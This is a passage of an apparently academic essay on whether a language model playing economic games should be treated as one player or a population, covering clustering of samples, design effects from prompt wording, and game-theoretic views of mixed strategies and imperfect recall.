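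So the match was between averages, and different mixtures of people can produce the same average. The original experimenters had sorted their participants into types by their choices across games. Optimists (20%) cooperated when mutual cooperation paid more than defecting alone, and pessimists (21%) cooperated when cooperating alone paid more than mutual defection. Envious participants (30%) cooperated only if a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector. Trustful participants (17%) always cooperated, and the remaining 12% followed no consistent rule.

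If the people with no rule cooperate half the time, these types predict 43% cooperation in the stag hunts and 44% in the snowdrift games. The rates are nearly the same even though the optimists cooperate only in the stag hunts and the pessimists only in the snowdrift games. Llama could match both rates without containing either type. Each of its plays was separate, so no simulated participant appeared in two games, and nobody could sort the participants into optimists and pessimists. Cera Palatsi and colleagues aimed at overall patterns rather than individuals. On those terms their result is a useful forecast of average cooperation, but it isn't evidence that 20 fresh conversations contain 20 different people.

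### Default temperatures and the representative individual

Wang and colleagues, the economists who reviewed twelve published experiments, draw on both readings in their advice. They recommend using each model's default temperature because human participants differ from one another, and simulated ones should be able to differ too. But they advise against personas unless the research requires them, arguing that language models are "counterparts to representative individuals from the general human population".

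If each draw is a different member of the public, the draws must vary, and should vary about as much as people do. By contrast, a representative individual in economics doesn't need to vary, because it is usually one imagined decision-maker who stands in for everybody.

Their own data allow a rough check. They collected 100 valid answers from each of four models in each of five decisions, such as how much of $100 to give away, using default temperatures and no personas. They measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of the answers by the range of permitted choices and averaging over the five decisions. The average was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. The smaller models varied more, at 0.110 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.218 for Llama-3.1-8B.

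The defaults therefore don't reliably produce human variety. Temperature doesn't explain the differences between models either, because GPT-4o had the highest default, at 1, yet Llama's answers spread four times as widely as GPT-4o's at a default of 0.6. Wang and colleagues themselves found no significant effect of temperature, so it is an odd setting to rely on for variety. They also recommend fixing the seed, which can remove the variation.

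Their test of human-likeness favours a model that behaves like one representative individual. They repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from the human data, then asked which was more likely under the human distribution. GPT-4o passed in every game, even though it gave away exactly $50 every time in the dictator game. Llama, whose spread was closest to people's, failed in two games. A model can do well on this test by always giving a common human answer, while one with the right amount of spread can still do badly if many of its answers are rare among people.

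The two recommendations are compatible if the researcher wants a typical choice and averages out the sampling variation. They conflict if she wants to study how people differ, because she then needs evidence that the draws differ in the ways people do, and using a default temperature can't provide it.

### Crowds without independent errors

An early objection to simulated populations came from Aher and colleagues' own experiments. In a wisdom-of-crowds study, many people estimate a quantity, such as the height of a building, and the average is often better than most of the individual guesses. This works because people make different mistakes. Each person's error is

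error = b + e

where b is the part that everybody shares and e is her own. In the average, the individual parts tend to cancel while b remains. With 100 people whose own errors have a standard deviation of 20 metres, the individual part of the average's error has a standard deviation of only 2 metres.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues recount that the newer models Aher and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, often gave exactly the right answer, which Aher and colleagues called "hyper-accuracy distortion". The simulated crowd had no individual errors to cancel, so it couldn't reproduce the crowd effect. The draws were still statistically independent, but any mistake in what the model had learned would go into b, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

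A prisoner's dilemma has no correct answer in the way an estimation question does, but a model's answers can still lack variety if it treats one option as the sensible one. In Horton's dictator games, GPT-3's choices varied no more than GPT-4's estimates did.

Defenders can reply that further training caused the problem. Cera Palatsi and colleagues blame the training that improves factual accuracy, and Shanahan and colleagues' account was about base models. A model that has learned to be a helpful assistant may play that one character by default and still be able to play others. I can't be sure how well this reply defends the idea of an implicit population, but the reply doesn't help a researcher who samples a commercial assistant under its default prompt.

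 The reply works better for explicit populations, where a prompt asks for the other characters.

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this view in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. They described each player to GPT-4.1 with a few trait scores, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". Five traits with five levels each make 3,125 types. They sampled ten choices per type in each of ten game roles and looked for the mixture of types whose choices best matched people's. The human data covered 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly university students.

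Under the default prompt, GPT-4.1's choices usually fell on one or two values. Mixtures based on three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) largely overlapped with the human distributions in most games. But Jackson and colleagues fitted a separate mixture to each game, so this result doesn't show that one population can match human play in all of them.

Their analysis of individuals is a stricter test, because one type has to fit everything a person did. For 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, the median error fell from 28.8% of the range of choices under the default prompt to 13.2% with the best single trait. Types fitted to a person's other games also predicted that person's choice in a new game. Their average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game, compared with 1.43 times for guessing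 a random person's choice. The plays in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study could not show this consistency across games, because each play was separate.

Even so, 448 of the 1,734 people had no type within 10% of their choices. Irrelevant traits, such as a liking for the colour orange, also improved the fit over the default prompt, because any source of variety gives the fitting procedure more options. The economic traits did better than the irrelevant ones, especially in combination, so the choice of traits also matters. Jackson and colleagues accept that GPT-4.1's response to "Altruism" may not correspond to altruism in people.

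A model given a demographic persona, such as a nurse, may cooperate as other people imagine nurses would. Wang and colleagues point out that people rarely state their own age, sex or occupation in the text used to train models, and that when an identity does appear, somebody else is usually describing it. In their games, personas significantly changed the models' choices in 35.7% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that the choices moved closer to those of the people described.

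Explicit populations also don't show how cooperative the model itself is. In Horton's experiment and in the type-vector study, human data determined the share of each type in the mixture. If a fitted population is 30% altruists, that percentage describes the people in the data, and GPT-4.1 contributes only its portrayal of an altruist.

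## The view that a model is neither, and how each view counts observations

The one-player and population readings each fit a language model into a category that experimental economists already had, a participant or a sample of participants. Lin (2027), a psychologist, argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that models are neither individual participants whose repeated answers a researcher can simply average, nor populations of independently varying people from which the researcher can generalise in the ordinary way. Lin cites in support Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) and *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025).

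Averaging one person's answers makes sense if her attitude stays the same while her moods and slips vary. Averaging a model's answers removes the randomness of sampling but leaves any effect of the prompt's wording. Lin describes work by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Sampling ten thousand answers with each pair of labels would give two precise but contradictory averages, and there would be no more reason to treat one than the other as the model's own preference.

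The comparison with a population fails for a different reason. Lin accepts that fresh conversations with the same prompt and settings may be independent draws from the model's output distribution, but they all come from one set of weights and one training history. A researcher who samples 1,000 people learns about people outside the sample because each participant brings individual differences to it. If she samples 1,000 conversations instead, she learns more about a single output distribution.

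Lin doesn't say what a model is instead. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), a companion article, sets out a procedure that doesn't require an answer. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently, such as a conversation or a prompt variant. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If she averages 20 runs for each of several models and compares the averages, she has 20 observations per model, but the unit of analysis is the model.

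This is the levels reading in practice, and the same rules apply to people. A participant who reads 40 sentences in a psychology experiment produces 40 observations but is still one participant. The levels reading therefore seems to be mostly good statistics rather than a third view of what a model is. This is a strength, because defenders of the other two readings can use the procedure without changing their minds about the model.

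### The levels in a game experiment

Suppose four models each play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The researcher runs 25 games for each model under each of 20 prompt variants.

| Level | Number in the study | What observations at this level have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | Weights and training |
| Prompt variant | 20 | Wording, labels and order of options |
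| Conversation, or linked conversations that make up one game | 2,000 | The history of play |
| Seat in the game | 4,000 | One side's own past moves |
| Round | 40,000 moves | Nothing further |

The 40,000 moves might amount to four observations or to thousands, depending on the claim. For a claim that newer models cooperate less than older ones, the researcher has four observations, one per model. For a claim that one model cooperates however the game is worded, she has 20, one per wording. For a claim about how often that model cooperates under one wording, she has 25, one per game.

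### Two seats in one game

When one model fills both seats of a one-shot game, with a separate call for each seat, each game counts as two players for a given prompt, because neither choice can affect the other. In a repeated game, each seat's prompt contains the other's moves from the second round on, so the seats are no longer independent and the game doesn't count as two players. If both seats played the grim-trigger strategy that GPT-4 followed in the experiment by Akata and colleagues, one defection by either would soon make both defect for the rest of the game.

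Suppose the researcher runs 100 games and calculates a cooperation rate for each of the 200 seats. If the two rates in a game have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the overall average is 1.8 times what it would be with independent seats, so the 200 seats give about as much information as 111 independent ones. She can avoid this problem by averaging the two rates in each game and analysing the 100 averages.

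The correlation can also be negative. In a repeated snowdrift game, for example, one seat may settle into cooperating while the other defects. Treating the seats as independent would then overstate the uncertainty about the overall cooperation rate. Using each game's average as a single observation avoids this problem too.

To compare the seats, for example when one has a greedy persona and the other a fair one, the researcher should calculate the difference between them within each game and analyse those differences.

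### How each reading counts a typical study

The next table applies the three readings to a simpler study. One model plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma under 20 prompt variants, with 50 fresh conversations for each, which gives 1,000 draws. The levels reading has three rows because the unit it counts depends on the claim.

| Reading | Unit | Number of units | Right test | What the result generalises to |
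|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | The model | 1 player, seen making 1,000 decisions | Confidence interval for the player's cooperation rate, allowing each wording its own rate | The same player's later choices under these 20 wordings |
| Population | A simulated character | 1,000, if each conversation produces a new character | Confidence interval for the share of cooperators, allowing each wording its own share | Other characters that the model would produce under these 20 wordings |
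| Levels, for a claim about these wordings | A conversation | 1,000 | Same interval as in the two rows above | New conversations under these 20 wordings |
| Levels, for a claim about the game however worded | A prompt variant | 20 | Test on the 20 cooperation rates | Other wordings like the ones sampled |
| Levels, for a claim about language models | A model | 1 | None | Nothing beyond this model |

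The one-player and population readings lead to the same interval here and differ only in what it describes. The population reading doesn't remove the problem of wording either, since the 50 characters drawn under one variant all come from the same prompt. When a researcher creates the population explicitly with persona prompts, those prompts are a further level. If she wrote 15 personas and wants to generalise to other personas, she has 15 units, however many times she samples each one.

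None of these rows extends to human beings. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns against treating a model's answers as random draws from a human population. A model told to be a Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, without sampling any farmers. More draws can therefore make a conclusion about people worse. In the experiment by Cera Palatsi and colleagues, Llama cooperated in 40% of 2,420 plays and people cooperated in 48%. Counting the plays as 2,420 people gives an interval of about 38% to 42%, which excludes the human rate, and more plays would exclude it more firmly. Madden recommends a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that uses human data to limit how many simulated answers count.

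The risk of false findings is considerable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Inflated sample sizes may explain part of this, but models also tend to give less varied answers than people and are sometimes wrong about how people respond.

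### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

To find out how much information the 1,000 draws carry about the game in other wordings, the researcher needs to know how much the wordings differ. Let Y be 1 if a draw is cooperative and 0 if it isn't, and let p(v) be the model's probability of cooperating under wording v. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var[p(v)] + E[p(v) × (1 − p(v))]

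The first part is the variance between wordings. The second is the average variance within a wording, which comes from sampling. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share that lies between wordings:

ρ = Var[p(v)] / Var(Y)

If ρ is 0, every wording gives the same cooperation rate. If ρ is 1, a given wording produces the same choice on every draw, so 50 draws from it give the researcher no more information than one.

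*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) applies the same law to human participants, with people in place of wordings. The variance between people is the population's heterogeneity, and the variance within a person is her inconsistency. Kenny and colleagues point out that sampling one fixed model and prompt repeatedly measures how much the output varies but doesn't establish that the model has reproduced the heterogeneity of people.

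The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between two draws that have the same wording. The earlier claim that fresh conversations are independent holds once the wording is fixed. But if the wording is one of many the researcher might have used, a cooperative first draw suggests that she picked one that encourages cooperation, so the second draw is more likely to be cooperative too.

With k wordings and m draws for each, every draw has m − 1 companions that are correlated with it. The variance of the overall average is therefore larger than it would be with independent draws, by a factor known as the design effect:

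design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of draws by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 20 wordings have a mean cooperation rate of 0.6 and ρ is 0.5. This would happen, for instance, if the model cooperated about 88% of the time under 12 of the wordings and about 18% under the other eight. A researcher who ignores the wordings calculates the standard error as

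√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155

and reports a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63%. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The correct standard error is therefore 0.0155 × √25.5, or 0.078, and the interval runs from about 45% to 75%. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 25.5, or about 39. The researcher can no longer say whether the model usually cooperates.

A smaller correlation reduces the effective sample size less. The 1,000 draws would be equivalent to about 169 independent draws if ρ were 0.1, and about 671 if ρ were 0.01.

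### Why more seeds don't help

The same standard error can be written as two terms. In the example, the variance of 0.24 divides into 0.12 between wordings and 0.12 within them, so

variance of the average = 0.12 / k + 0.12 / (k × m)

Running more seeds raises m, which appears only in the second term. That term is already tiny, at 0.00012, against 0.006 for the first. Different ways of spending the draws therefore give very different precision:

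| Wordings | Draws per wording | Total draws | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.347 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.0782 | 39 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.0775 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0363 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0155 | 1,000 |

Taking ten times as many draws per wording adds the equivalent of one observation, while spreading the original 1,000 draws over 100 wordings adds the equivalent of more than 140.

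Even the first row makes a study with one prompt look more informative than it is, because it uses the value of ρ from the study with 20 prompts. A thousand draws from one prompt don't show how the model responds to other wordings, so they can't be used to estimate ρ. The researcher would report the same narrow interval whether rewording the prompt would change nothing or reverse the result.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, develops a general version of this calculation for tests in which models answer questions or judge other models' answers. For a single model at a single temperature, with games in place of questions, his formula simplifies to

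variance of the average = G / n + W / k + I / (n × k) + S / (n × k × m)

Here n is the number of games, G is the variance between games, W is the variance between wordings, I measures how much the effect of wording varies between games, and S is the variance between repeated draws. The number of repetitions, m, again divides only the last term. A study with a single game also leaves G undivided, so it provides little evidence about cooperation in other games, however many wordings it covers.

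In one of Messing's simulations, leaving out the other terms made confidence intervals less reliable as the number of comparisons grew. The simulation used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but replaced the voters with language models acting as judges. Messing defined the true value as the average over three judges and five prompts. A 95% confidence interval should contain that value 95% of the time. With one judge and one prompt, the usual interval did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time. The additional comparisons narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt, which differed from the average over all of them.

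Wording mattered much less in some of Messing's other data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. But Messing had dropped a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to be cut off. Including that prompt and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share to 70%. The size of ρ therefore depends partly on which rewordings the researcher accepts as versions of the same task. Games may also not have values as low as MMLU's, because exam questions have correct answers that hold a model to one choice across wordings, and the prisoner's dilemma has no such answer.

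### A medical study that lost its result

*Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) overturned a published finding by accounting for clustering. In the original study, von Wedel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 favoured prestigious universities when it reviewed medical abstracts. They paired each of 30 abstracts with 30 universities, ten from each of three tiers, and ran each of the 900 combinations 250 times, for a total of 225,000 decisions. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with top-tier affiliations, 37.5% with mid-tier ones and 36.7% with low-tier ones.

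Treating all the decisions as independent, Gallo and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 1.04 times as high for the top tier as for the middle tier (95% interval 1.02 to 1.06, p < 0.001). When they fitted a model that allowed for differences between abstracts and between universities, the ratio became 1.07 (interval 0.95 to 1.22, p = 0.27). The difference between the middle and low tiers was also no longer statistically significant.

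The intraclass correlation was 0.69. With 250 repetitions, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.69, or about 173, so each set of 250 decisions gave about as much information as 1.45 independent ones. Varying the prompts didn't necessarily lower the correlation, which was 0.73 in a second dataset where the researchers had used several prompting strategies for medical diagnosis.

In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, von Wedel and colleagues said that repeated responses might be independent samples, given the model's complexity and randomness. They were right about the 250 responses to a single combination of abstract and university. But their conclusion was about bias towards universities in general, and to support it, responses about the same university should be grouped.

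The 173-fold reduction probably overstates the loss for this question. Some abstracts were much more acceptable than others, which raises the intraclass correlation. But every abstract appeared with every university, so those differences cancel when the tiers are compared. The interval for the odds ratio became about seven times as wide, whereas a 173-fold loss would have made it about 13 times as wide. The main limit seems to have been the number of universities, only ten per tier. Gallo and colleagues suggest that von Wedel's team should have included more abstracts, but more universities would probably have helped more.

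The new analysis also doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was unbiased, because an interval of 0.95 to 1.22 includes preferences several times larger than the one originally reported.

### Choosing an analysis

The simplest correct method is to calculate one cooperation rate per wording and treat the 20 rates as the data. Lin recommends this when the goal is a summary for each group, and notes that it is mathematically equivalent to multilevel models when the groups are equal in size. This method can't use information about individual draws, such as the round of each choice.

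A mixed-effects model keeps every draw and adds a term for each wording. For a study that changes the payoffs, it might be

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × x + u(v) + w(v) × x

where P is the probability of cooperating and x is 0 under the old payoffs and 1 under the new ones. The term u(v) raises or lowers cooperation under wording v, and w(v) lets the effect of the payoffs differ between wordings. The model assumes that these terms come from a distribution with mean zero and estimates its variance. Leaving out w(v) is a common mistake. If the payoffs matter a lot under some wordings and hardly at all under others, a model without w(v) will be too confident about b.

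Clustered standard errors correct the estimate's uncertainty without changing the estimate. The calculation adds up the errors within each wording before squaring them. Independent errors mostly cancel when added, but if a wording shifts all 50 draws in the same direction, the errors accumulate and the standard error grows. In the worked example, the standard error is again about 0.078.

The cluster bootstrap gives a similar standard error by resampling. The researcher picks 20 wordings at random from her 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She keeps all 50 draws for each wording she picks and recalculates the cooperation rate. She repeats this a few thousand times and takes the standard deviation of those rates as the standard error. If she resampled individual draws instead of whole wordings, she would get the misleading 0.0155.

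All these methods need enough groups. Lin warns that ordinary clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 20 groups, and recommends corrected versions or a variant of the bootstrap as a check. With fewer than five models, the researcher should describe the models she tested and not generalise to others. The cluster bootstrap doesn't fix having too few groups, because resampling three models can't show how a fourth would behave.

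She must also decide which factors to treat as random, meaning their values are sampled from a larger set she wants to generalise to, and which to treat as fixed, meaning their values are the only ones of interest. Messing treats questions and prompt variants as random. He treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. He also treats temperature as fixed, comparing it to a dose.

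The same choices suit most game experiments, with a few additions. It is natural to treat paraphrases of the rules as random, since a prisoner's dilemma can be described in endless ways. The order of two options is better treated as fixed, because only two orders exist and the researcher can test both. A contrast between selfish and cooperative personas is fixed if it is the treatment, while the descriptions used for each attitude are random.

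### When the claim concerns one fixed prompt

One objection is that some researchers don't care about other wordings. A firm that will run one model with one prompt wants to know how often that configuration cooperates, so its standard error shouldn't include the variance between wordings.

The objection is correct for that claim. If the firm samples its own prompt 1,000 times and the model cooperates in 600, the standard error is 0.0155 and the interval is 57% to 63%. Lin lists treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants among the threats to validity because it makes confidence intervals too narrow. Here the interval is the right width, and the only mistake would be to call the completions participants. Messing similarly concedes that his own method gives wider intervals than necessary when the target is a fixed set of judges and prompts, since they then contain the true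 value 99% to 100% of the time.

By the same reasoning, if the firm uses exactly the study's 20 prompts in equal proportions, only the variance within wordings matters, and the standard error is √(0.12 / 1,000), or 0.011. The usual formula gives 0.0155, which is about 40% too large for a claim about these 20 wordings and about five times too small for a claim about other wordings.

However, the objection applies to fewer studies than it might seem to. A firm may fix its own instructions, but its customers' messages vary, and each one changes the prompt. Fixing the prompt doesn't make the rounds of one game independent either, so a firm interested in repeated bargaining should still count games, not rounds, as observations. If the provider updates the model, the old interval describes a configuration that no longer exists.

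Suppose that under one prompt, model A cooperates in 600 of 1,000 draws and model B in 500. The difference is highly significant and real for that prompt, but another wording could raise B's rate and lower A's. A researcher who concludes that A is more cooperative in general is making a claim about wordings she didn't test, and for that claim her 2,000 draws count as one observation.

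## Why choice frequencies cannot decide between the readings

Better statistics make a cooperation rate more reliable, but they don't settle whether the rate describes one player or many characters. Game theorists faced the same problem with human players decades before language models were tested in games. Their results explain why collecting more choices, or longer sequences of choices, doesn't solve it.

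### What game theorists meant by mixing

John Nash gave two accounts of mixed strategies in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Both concern what is now called a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. In the account that became standard, rational players who know the whole game play it once. In the other, which Nash called "mass action", each position in the game has a large population of participants, and each play matches one randomly drawn member of each population. Each participant can use a pure strategy, and if 60% of a population cooperate, a partner faces the same odds and average payoff as against a single player who cooperates with probability 0.6.

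The mathematician Harold Kuhn pointed out at a Nobel seminar that Nash put neither account in his other publications (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Reinhard Selten said at the same seminar that game theorists had treated mixing as conscious randomisation, while biologists found mass action natural because animals inherit their strategies and don't deliberate over them.

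In his mass-action interpretation, Nash expected equilibrium because he supposed that participants learn from experience which pure strategies have the highest payoffs and then use only those. Characters in fresh conversations learn nothing from one another. Their choice frequencies can still be treated as a mixed strategy, as Nash proposed, but his reason for expecting equilibrium doesn't apply to them.

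Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, addressed a different difficulty. In a mixed equilibrium, a player expects the same payoff from every action in the mix, so she has no reason to stick to the right probabilities. Harsanyi's solution was to let payoffs fluctuate slightly. In matching pennies, suppose each player receives a tiny bonus of ε × t for choosing heads, where t is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and only she knows its value. If her opponent chooses heads half the time, heads and tails are worth the same to her apart from the bonus, so she chooses heads when t is positive and tails when it is negative. Her opponent does the same. Each always has a definite preference, but to an observer both appear to mix 50–50. Harsanyi proved that almost all mixed equilibria can arise this way, a result known as purification.

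The bonus t could be one player's passing mood or the lasting taste of one member of a population. A single choice from each player can't distinguish the two. When a language model reasons before it answers, the sampled reasoning can shift its choice as t does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Harsanyi's small fluctuations can't overturn the full-point advantage of defecting. A 60% rate there needs large differences in how much the player values the partner's points, but those differences could also be within one player or between members of a population.

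Other theorists place the probability elsewhere. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as what the other players believe that player will do, so the player need not randomise. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines Harsanyi's idea with the older idea that players mix to conceal their choices. It gives each player a private estimate of the chance that the opponent has found out the player's own strategy.

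In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) complained that theorists' usual interpretation of "strategy" doesn't match how they apply the word, which often causes confusion. For Rubinstein, an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan and the considerations that make it optimal. By that standard, two model configurations that both cooperate 60% of the time might have different strategies, or none, and we couldn't tell from their choice frequencies.

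### Two games in one conversation

Since single moves can't separate the readings, the natural next step is to look at pairs. Suppose a model plays two one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against different partners in the same conversation, with the first game still in view during the second. These are the shares of conversations with each outcome under three descriptions of the player:

| Who is playing | Cooperates in both | Cooperates in one | Defects in both |
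|---|---|---|---|
| One player who cooperates with probability 0.6, afresh each time | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| A population in which 60% always cooperate and 40% always defect | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One player who randomises in the first game and then repeats its own move | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |

If a researcher runs 100 conversations and finds no split pairs, she can reject the player who randomises afresh, who would have produced about 48 of them. But she can't choose between the population and the player who repeats itself, because both predict the same results. A player who repeats itself is plausible for a system trained to continue a text consistently.

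Frequencies that fit a single player can also come from a population. A result of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 for cooperating twice, once and never fits one player tossing a weighted coin. It also fits a population in which 36% of characters always cooperate, 24% cooperate first and then defect, 24% do the reverse, and 16% always defect. Characters who plan to treat their second partner worse than their first are a little odd, but the frequencies can't exclude them.

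### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn showed in 1953 that the problem isn't peculiar to this small example. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state his theorem, a game has perfect recall if and only if, for each mixed strategy, there is a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities of reaching each point in the game. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define a player's experience as the sequence of situations she has faced and the actions she took in them. She has perfect recall if any two positions she can't tell apart have the same experience behind them, which means that she never forgets what she knew or did.

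A population of characters with fixed plans is a mixed strategy in which chance draws the plan. To build the matching behaviour strategy, take the characters whose plans fit the player's moves so far and find the share of them who would cooperate now:

P(cooperate | moves so far) = share of characters whose plans fit the moves so far and cooperate next / share of characters whose plans fit the moves so far

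The earlier population had 50 characters who always cooperate, 30 who always defect and 20 who toss a coin. On average, the coin-tossers split into four groups of five, one for each sequence of two moves. A character drawn at random therefore cooperates on the first move with probability 60/100, or 0.60. The probability of cooperating on the second move is 55/60, or about 0.92, after cooperating and 5/40, or 0.125, after defecting. A single player who follows these three probabilities cooperates twice with probability 60/100 × 55/60 = 0.55, once with probability 0.10 and never with probability 0.35. The population gives the same result, with an average of 55 of the 100 characters cooperating twice, 10 once and 35 never. The match is exact because the 60 in the first fraction cancels the 60 in the second.

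Kuhn's result holds for any finite number of moves and for any behaviour by the other players. A language model that sees the full record of a conversation meets the condition, because the record contains everything it has been told and every move it has made. The researcher could therefore run 50 games in each conversation, learn the probability of every possible sequence of moves, and still describe the results either as one player's rule or as a population of players.

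She might reasonably prefer the shorter description, though. A rule that may depend on all of a player's earlier moves needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 probabilities to cover ten moves, whereas the population in the example needs two shares and a coin. The theorem guarantees that a single rule exists but doesn't limit how complicated it is.

### Moves that the experimenter imposes

With people, an experimenter can go beyond choice frequencies by sometimes overriding a participant's first move and making her defect. In the second game, a committed cooperator should go back to cooperating, while someone who merely repeats her last move should defect again. In ordinary play the two look identical, because neither ever intends to cooperate with a defection already on her record.

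A researcher can do the same to a language model by typing the first move into the conversation in place of the model's own answer. But here she knows the result before she starts. The model computes the probabilities of its next token from its weights and the text so far, and nothing in that calculation depends on who wrote the text:

P(next move | text, model wrote it) = P(next move | text, researcher wrote it)

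The next table compares people drawn from the population in the last example with a model whose sampled moves follow the same frequencies. Each figure is the chance of cooperating in the second game.

| First move | People of fixed types | Language model, identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated by choice | 92% | 92% |
| Researcher imposed cooperation | 60% | 92% |
| Defected by choice | 12.5% | 12.5% |
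| Researcher imposed defection | 60% | 12.5% |

A person's free choice reveals something about her that was already there. An imposed move doesn't, so the prediction for her second move returns to the population average of 60%. For the model, the text contains everything that could predict its second move, so it has no hidden type that could stay the same when the text is changed.

Suppose a researcher takes 60 conversations that all open with the same prompt and the same cooperative move, and samples the second move 100 times in each. If each conversation contained a definite person, the committed cooperators would cooperate every time and the coin-tossers about half the time. But the conversations are identical up to the second move, so each would give about 92 cooperative moves in 100, apart from sampling error, and the intraclass correlation between conversations would be zero.

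The network's activations might well represent a generous or a selfish speaker. But the software computes them from the text, so the same text produces the same speaker, apart from the rounding differences that affect hosted models.

"Text" here means everything the model reads, including hidden notes. If a model reasons before its first move and the software keeps that reasoning in view, the reasoning can lead the model to keep playing the same character, for example through a statement that the player wants to be loyal to partners. A researcher who types in "cooperate" without any reasoning has created a different text, so the second move may differ. If the software deletes the reasoning after each answer, only the visible moves can carry information into the next game.

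This counts against one version of the population reading, in which the start of a conversation draws a particular person who stays the same whatever follows. It doesn't count against Shanahan and colleagues' version, in which the text narrows a set of possible characters without ever picking one. On their account, an inserted cooperative move should narrow the set exactly as a sampled one does. Here too, the single rule built by Kuhn's method makes the same prediction, so interfering with the model's moves can't decide between these two accounts, though it works well for people.

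### Players who forget

The model has no record of its earlier moves across fresh conversations, so Kuhn's condition fails and the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose the model plays the two prisoner's dilemmas in separate conversations. A behaviour strategy then gives it independent probabilities of cooperating, p in the first game and q in the second. Split pairs occur with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is zero only if p and q are both 0 or both 1, so no behaviour strategy can produce the pattern of 0.60, 0 and 0.40.

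A mixed strategy can still link the two moves, even though the player has forgotten the first one, if chance draws the plan "cooperate in both" or "defect in both" before the first game. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994), a Virginia Tech dissertation, makes the general point that without perfect recall, mixed strategies contain a kind of information that behaviour strategies don't.

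So frequencies could distinguish a lasting character from a forgetful player here, but the way the software works already settles the question. With the configuration fixed, fresh conversations are independent, so the pairs will occur with frequencies 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and a character lasts at most one conversation. If a product stores notes about a user and adds them to later prompts, those notes are part of the text again, and the argument about inserted text applies. Reusing a seed on a fully reproducible server has the same effect as drawing a plan in advance, but only until somebody rewords the prompt.

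In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a forgetful driver leaves a bar at night and has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one.

A driver who cannot tell the first exit from the second has two pure strategies. He can leave at any exit he meets, which earns 0, or never leave, which earns 1. Choosing between these plans at random before the trip never gets him home, because neither plan passes the first exit and takes the second. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time and earns 1.25 on average. His best rule is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which earns 4/3 on average. A language model that receives an identical prompt at every exit,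 with no history, is in the driver's position. It can produce sequences of choices that no population of characters with fixed plans for the whole trip could.

The forgetful player can also be read as an organisation, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein attribute to Isbell (1957). The organisation's many agents share the same interests and act at different moments on common instructions, and it forgets because its agents can't communicate. This fairly describes a firm that runs one configuration in thousands of separate conversations. The question of whether there is one player or many therefore remains, though it is now about agents rather than characters.

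The driver's reasoning depends on which description he accepts. Suppose he reconsiders at an exit and assumes that whatever he decides now he will also do at the other exit. He would then stick only to a rule of leaving with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19 on average, less than the 4/3 he could have had. If he instead treats the driver at the other exit as a twin who will leave with probability 1/3 regardless of what he does now, he can keep to a rule of leaving with probability 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning appealing but neither universally valid.

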